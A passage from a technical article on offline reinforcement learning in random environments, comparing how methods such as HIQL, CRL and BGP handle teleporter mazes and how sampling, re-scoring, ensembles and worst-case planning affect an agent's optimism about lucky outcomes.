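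| Agent, maze and data | Imitation | GCIVL | GCIQL | QRL | CRL | HIQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, large, navigate | 24 | 16 | 34 | 75 | 83 | 91 |
| Ant, teleport, navigate | 26 | 39 | 35 | 35 | 53 | 42 |
| Ant, teleport, stitch | 31 | 39 | 17 | 24 | 31 | 36 |
| Ant, teleport, explore | 2 | 32 | 7 | 2 | 20 | 34 |
| Point, large, navigate | 29 | 45 | 34 | 86 | 39 | 58 |
| Point, teleport, navigate | 25 | 45 | 24 | 4 | 24 | 18 |
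| Point, teleport, stitch | 31 | 44 | 25 | 9 | 4 | 34 |

GCIQL is implicit Q-learning with the goal as an extra input. GCIVL and HIQL keep only the state value $V$ and fit an expectile of the reward plus the next state's value, which doesn't separate good actions from good luck. *Dual Advantage Fields* (2026) confirms that an expectile above 0.5 biases such values upwards when the dynamics are random. For the two gambles with $\tau = 0.9$, a state-value method learns a value of 7.5, more than either action is worth. Its policy then imitates the recorded actions, giving more weight to those after which the value rose more. With the same weighting as before, it takes action 1 with probability 0.98, because the +10 outcomes get by far the most weight.

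HIQL also treats some outcomes as choices. *Diffusion Subgoal Planning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes HIQL as having a high-level policy that proposes a state to reach several steps later and a low-level policy that tries to get there. The proposed subgoal can be a convenient white hole, even though the agent can't control which exit it gets. The paper's own method generates subgoals with a diffusion model instead of comparing values. This removes one source of noise in long tasks, but the model still learns from states that preceded success in the recordings, including lucky exits.

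QRL learns distances that obey the triangle inequality, which suits a deterministic maze, where the length of the shortest route through a place is the sum of the lengths of its parts. CRL learns how likely the recorded behaviour was to reach each goal, so its values account for the unlucky exits. Park and colleagues conclude that methods with only a state value struggle more with chance and that CRL is generally robust to it. The results for Ant with the navigate data support this, as scores are lower with teleporters by 49 points for HIQL, 40 for QRL and 30 for CRL. The largest drop is QRL's with the moving point, from 86% to 4%. But CRL does poorly with the moving point, with or without teleporters.

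GCIQL correctly averages over outcomes, which should give it an advantage over GCIVL, but it doesn't beat GCIVL in any of the five teleport rows. Its values may be too inaccurate over long distances for averaging out luck to help much. In Ant mazes without teleporters, it reached only 34% of the goals in the large maze and none in a larger one.

Success rates also don't show whether an agent is gambling. Suppose a black hole has three equally likely exits, of which one leads to the goal, one is a dead end, and one is neither. An agent that enters once succeeds a third of the time. If the third exit lets it try again, it succeeds half of the time, since the good exit and the dead end are equally likely to come first. An agent that correctly avoids the black holes but gets lost on the long way round can do worse than that. GCIVL scored 39% in Ant's teleport maze and 16% in the large maze, but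 this is only weak evidence that the teleporters helped it, because the layouts and goals also differ.

Two more years of work on better distances and ways of combining recordings did not solve these mazes. *Escaping Path Mirages in Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Bae, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) compares three newer methods on the five tasks with state inputs. TMD, which learns distances designed for random environments, reached 27% to 50% of the goals. CGCIVL, which keeps its value estimates low, reached 28% to 53%, and GAS, which plans over a graph of recorded states, reached 6% to 39%. The paper's own method, Branch-aware Graph Planning (BGP), reached 90% to 99%.

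BGP first trains a transformer to predict the next five steps of the recordings and measures how uncertain each prediction is. It groups the most uncertain states into clusters and uses them as landmarks, so many landmarks lie near black holes and other forks. It then plans a route from landmark to landmark. The cost of going from landmark $v_i$ to landmark $v_j$ on the way to goal $g$ is

$$e_g(v_i, v_j) = \mathbb{E}_{s_i,\, s_k}\big[\big(d(s_k, g) - d(s_i, g)\big)_+\big]$$

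Here $s_i$ is a state near $v_i$, $s_k$ is a state in one of the regions that recorded episodes reached after $v_j$, and $d$ is the estimated distance to the goal. The plus sign means that only increases in distance count. The cost therefore covers all the places where a black hole can send the agent, and the planner chooses only where to walk, not where the black hole sends the agent. If one of those places is a dead end, its distance to the goal is infinite, and BGP removes the connection.

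The best evidence for this explanation is an ablation by Bae and colleagues. When they replaced this cost with the learned distance between two landmarks and kept the rest, average success with Ant on the navigate and stitch data fell from 91.2% to 44.3%. Choosing landmarks at random instead of by uncertainty gave 69.4%. The routes they plotted for the learned-distance cost went through the teleporters and succeeded about 33% of the time.

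They also varied the number of black holes from none to four. With the navigate data, HIQL did well without black holes and got worse as their number grew, while BGP hardly changed. With the stitch data, HIQL never reached the goal without black holes but reached it about a third of the time with them, so the added randomness made a bad agent look better. BGP's scores come from the best of several settings, which inflates them somewhat, but tuning alone is unlikely to explain a gap of 40 points or more.

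### Averaging samples, re-scoring and replanning

Planners with a model that can generate different futures can draw several for each action and compare the averages. With two draws for each of the two gambles, action 1 looks better only if both of its draws are +10, which happens a quarter of the time. Otherwise the planner takes action 2. It predicts $\tfrac14 \times 10 + \tfrac34 \times 5 = 6.25$ on average and earns $\tfrac34 \times 5 = 3.75$. More draws shrink the error further:

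| Draws per action | Planner takes action 1 | Predicted value | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 7.5 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 25% | 6.25 | 3.75 |
| 3 | 12.5% | 5.63 | 4.38 |
| 10 | 5.5% | 5.08 | 4.73 |
| Exact average | never | 5 | 5 |

A planner needs many more draws when disasters are rare. If an action gives a reward of 10 with probability 0.9 and −100 with probability 0.1, ten draws miss the loss 35% of the time, and the planner then values the action at 10 instead of its expected value of −1.

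The number of draws also grows exponentially with the depth of the plan, because the agent will see each outcome before it chooses again. With two actions, ten draws for each and five steps, a complete tree has $20^5$ endings, or 3.2 million. Villaflor and colleagues avoided step-by-step tree search in SPLT for this reason. A planner that saves computation by finding the best plan separately for each complete future is using hindsight optimisation, and it will overvalue the coin bet however many futures it draws. Averaging several draws from a deterministic model doesn't help, because every draw is the same.

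Re-scoring is a correction that takes less computation. The planner chooses a plan as before, then estimates its value again with new samples. With one draw per gamble, the planner still takes each action half of the time. The new estimate averages 0 for action 1 and 5 for action 2, so the forecast falls from 7.5 to 2.5 on average, which is what the planner earns. This removes the optimism, but the planner still earns 2.5 less than it could.

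A corrected forecast can still be useful if the agent has a safe alternative. In the coin bet, a planner that chose "heads" from one lucky draw would find with fresh samples that the bet is worth about 15, and it could take the sure 20 instead. If the planner re-scores many plans and picks the one with the highest new score, it is selecting for luck again, so that plan needs to be scored once more with fresh samples.

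Replanning lets the agent respond to an outcome only after it happens. That is enough when bad luck only causes a delay, as when a robot drops a block and picks it up again. In the teleport maze, the agent learns which exit it got only after entering the black hole, and if that exit is a dead end, no later plan can get it out. All six methods in Park and colleagues' comparison choose every action from the current state, so they already react to outcomes, yet none exceeded 53% success in the teleport mazes.

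### More search, more data and larger networks

More search with the same model makes the planner better at finding the plan the model rates highest. If the model predicts heads, every extra simulation of the coin bet gives 30 for calling heads. More search helps only when the tree contains chance nodes with accurate probabilities, and even then a small number of samples can mislead the planner.

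More data and larger networks reduce model error, so they are worth trying when the predictions are wrong. Paster and colleagues note that return-conditioned models became popular partly because they resemble large generative models, which keep improving with scale. But scale does not remove the optimism that comes from attributing lucky outcomes to actions. In the gambling example, a perfect model trained on unlimited data still gambles a third of the time. In the pedestrian example, a larger network that outputs a single position still predicts the middle of the road, only more precisely.

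### Ensembles and pessimism about unfamiliar states

Many offline planners guard against model error by training several networks and subtracting a penalty from a plan's value where the networks' predictions differ. *Deep autoregressive density nets vs neural ensembles for model-based offline reinforcement learning* (2024) explains that each network trains on its own random resampling of the data, so the predictions differ most where the data provide little information. The penalty is meant to measure the model's uncertainty from limited data and exclude the environment's randomness, which each network can learn separately as the spread of its predictions.

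Disagreement within an ensemble that works as intended doesn't measure randomness in the environment. Suppose five deterministic networks each learn from 10,000 encounters with the pedestrian, who steps one metre left or right with equal odds. All five predict the middle of the road, and their predictions differ by about one centimetre, since the standard error of the average is $1/\sqrt{10{,}000}$ metres. The planner therefore applies almost no penalty for disagreement and drives past.

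*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) proves a general version for networks that predict probabilities. If training has a single best solution, every network converges to the same hedged prediction, so their disagreement goes to zero. If the data leave the prediction open, the disagreement reflects the networks' random starting weights, and its size depends on a training setting. Disagreement also does not always indicate model error. In one family of latent world models, *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026) found that the correlation between disagreement and prediction error was 0.678 for behaviour like the task policy's but 0.027 for random behaviour.

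Pessimistic methods that don't use an ensemble, such as conservative Q-learning, have the same target as those that do. Villaflor and colleagues point out that such methods mainly discourage the agent from straying from the recorded data, so they do little to discourage a gamble that the recorded agent took thousands of times. Conservative Q-learning avoided the bad gamble in the tests by Paster and colleagues because it learns average values, and it would have done so without its penalty if the data covered every action.

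Models that predict a distribution do provide a signal of chance. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares two measures on a curve that has plenty of data and a noisy middle section. The entropy of the prediction, which measures how spread out it is, rises in the middle. The information the model could still gain from more data stays low there, because the model has already learned how noisy the section is. BGP uses predictive entropy to find forks in the recordings, but only to place landmarks. It uses the cost of each branch to decide whether a fork is dangerous.

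Subtracting a penalty for the spread of outcomes would make a planner avoid chance even when it is favourable. Suppose one action gives a reward of 100 or 3 with equal probability and another always gives 4. The first has a mean reward of 51.5 and a standard deviation of 48.5, so a planner that subtracts one standard deviation values it at 3 and chooses the second.

### The price of planning for the worst

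Worst-case planning makes the same choice in this example because the gamble's worst result is 3. Its forecast of 4 is exactly right, so a researcher who measured only optimism would find nothing wrong, but the agent gives up an average of 47.5 each time. Worst-case planning fails the test in the opposite way to beam search, because it takes the minimum over outcomes instead of the average.

Planning for the worst case is the right choice when an opponent picks the outcome, as in chess, or when the designer would accept a low average return to avoid a disaster. SPLT's results don't show how much this caution can lower the average return, because the front car in the two-car test braked so often that keeping a distance was also best on average.

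Another problem with sampling possible worlds is that the planner's caution depends on how many it draws. An event with probability 0.001 appears among the samples in 1.6% of decisions if the planner draws 16, and in 63% if it draws 1,000. The developer's choice of sample size therefore determines whether the agent takes the risk.

BGP combines the two rules. It averages over ordinary detours, but a single infinite distance makes the whole average infinite, so even a one-in-a-thousand chance of a dead end rules out a connection. This does little harm in mazes with a safe alternative route. Where every useful route carries a small risk of failure, the planner would need a hand-chosen finite penalty for getting stuck.

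Risk-sensitive methods offer a compromise. Villaflor and colleagues describe approaches that learn the whole distribution of returns and optimise a chosen summary of it. One common summary is the average over a set share of the worst outcomes, which equals the ordinary average when the share is 100% and approaches the worst case as the share shrinks. If a gamble pays 100 or 3 with equal probability and the alternative is a sure 4, such a planner gambles only if it averages over more than the worst 50.5% of outcomes. Even at a share of 50%, it takes the sure 4 over a gamble that averages 51.5.
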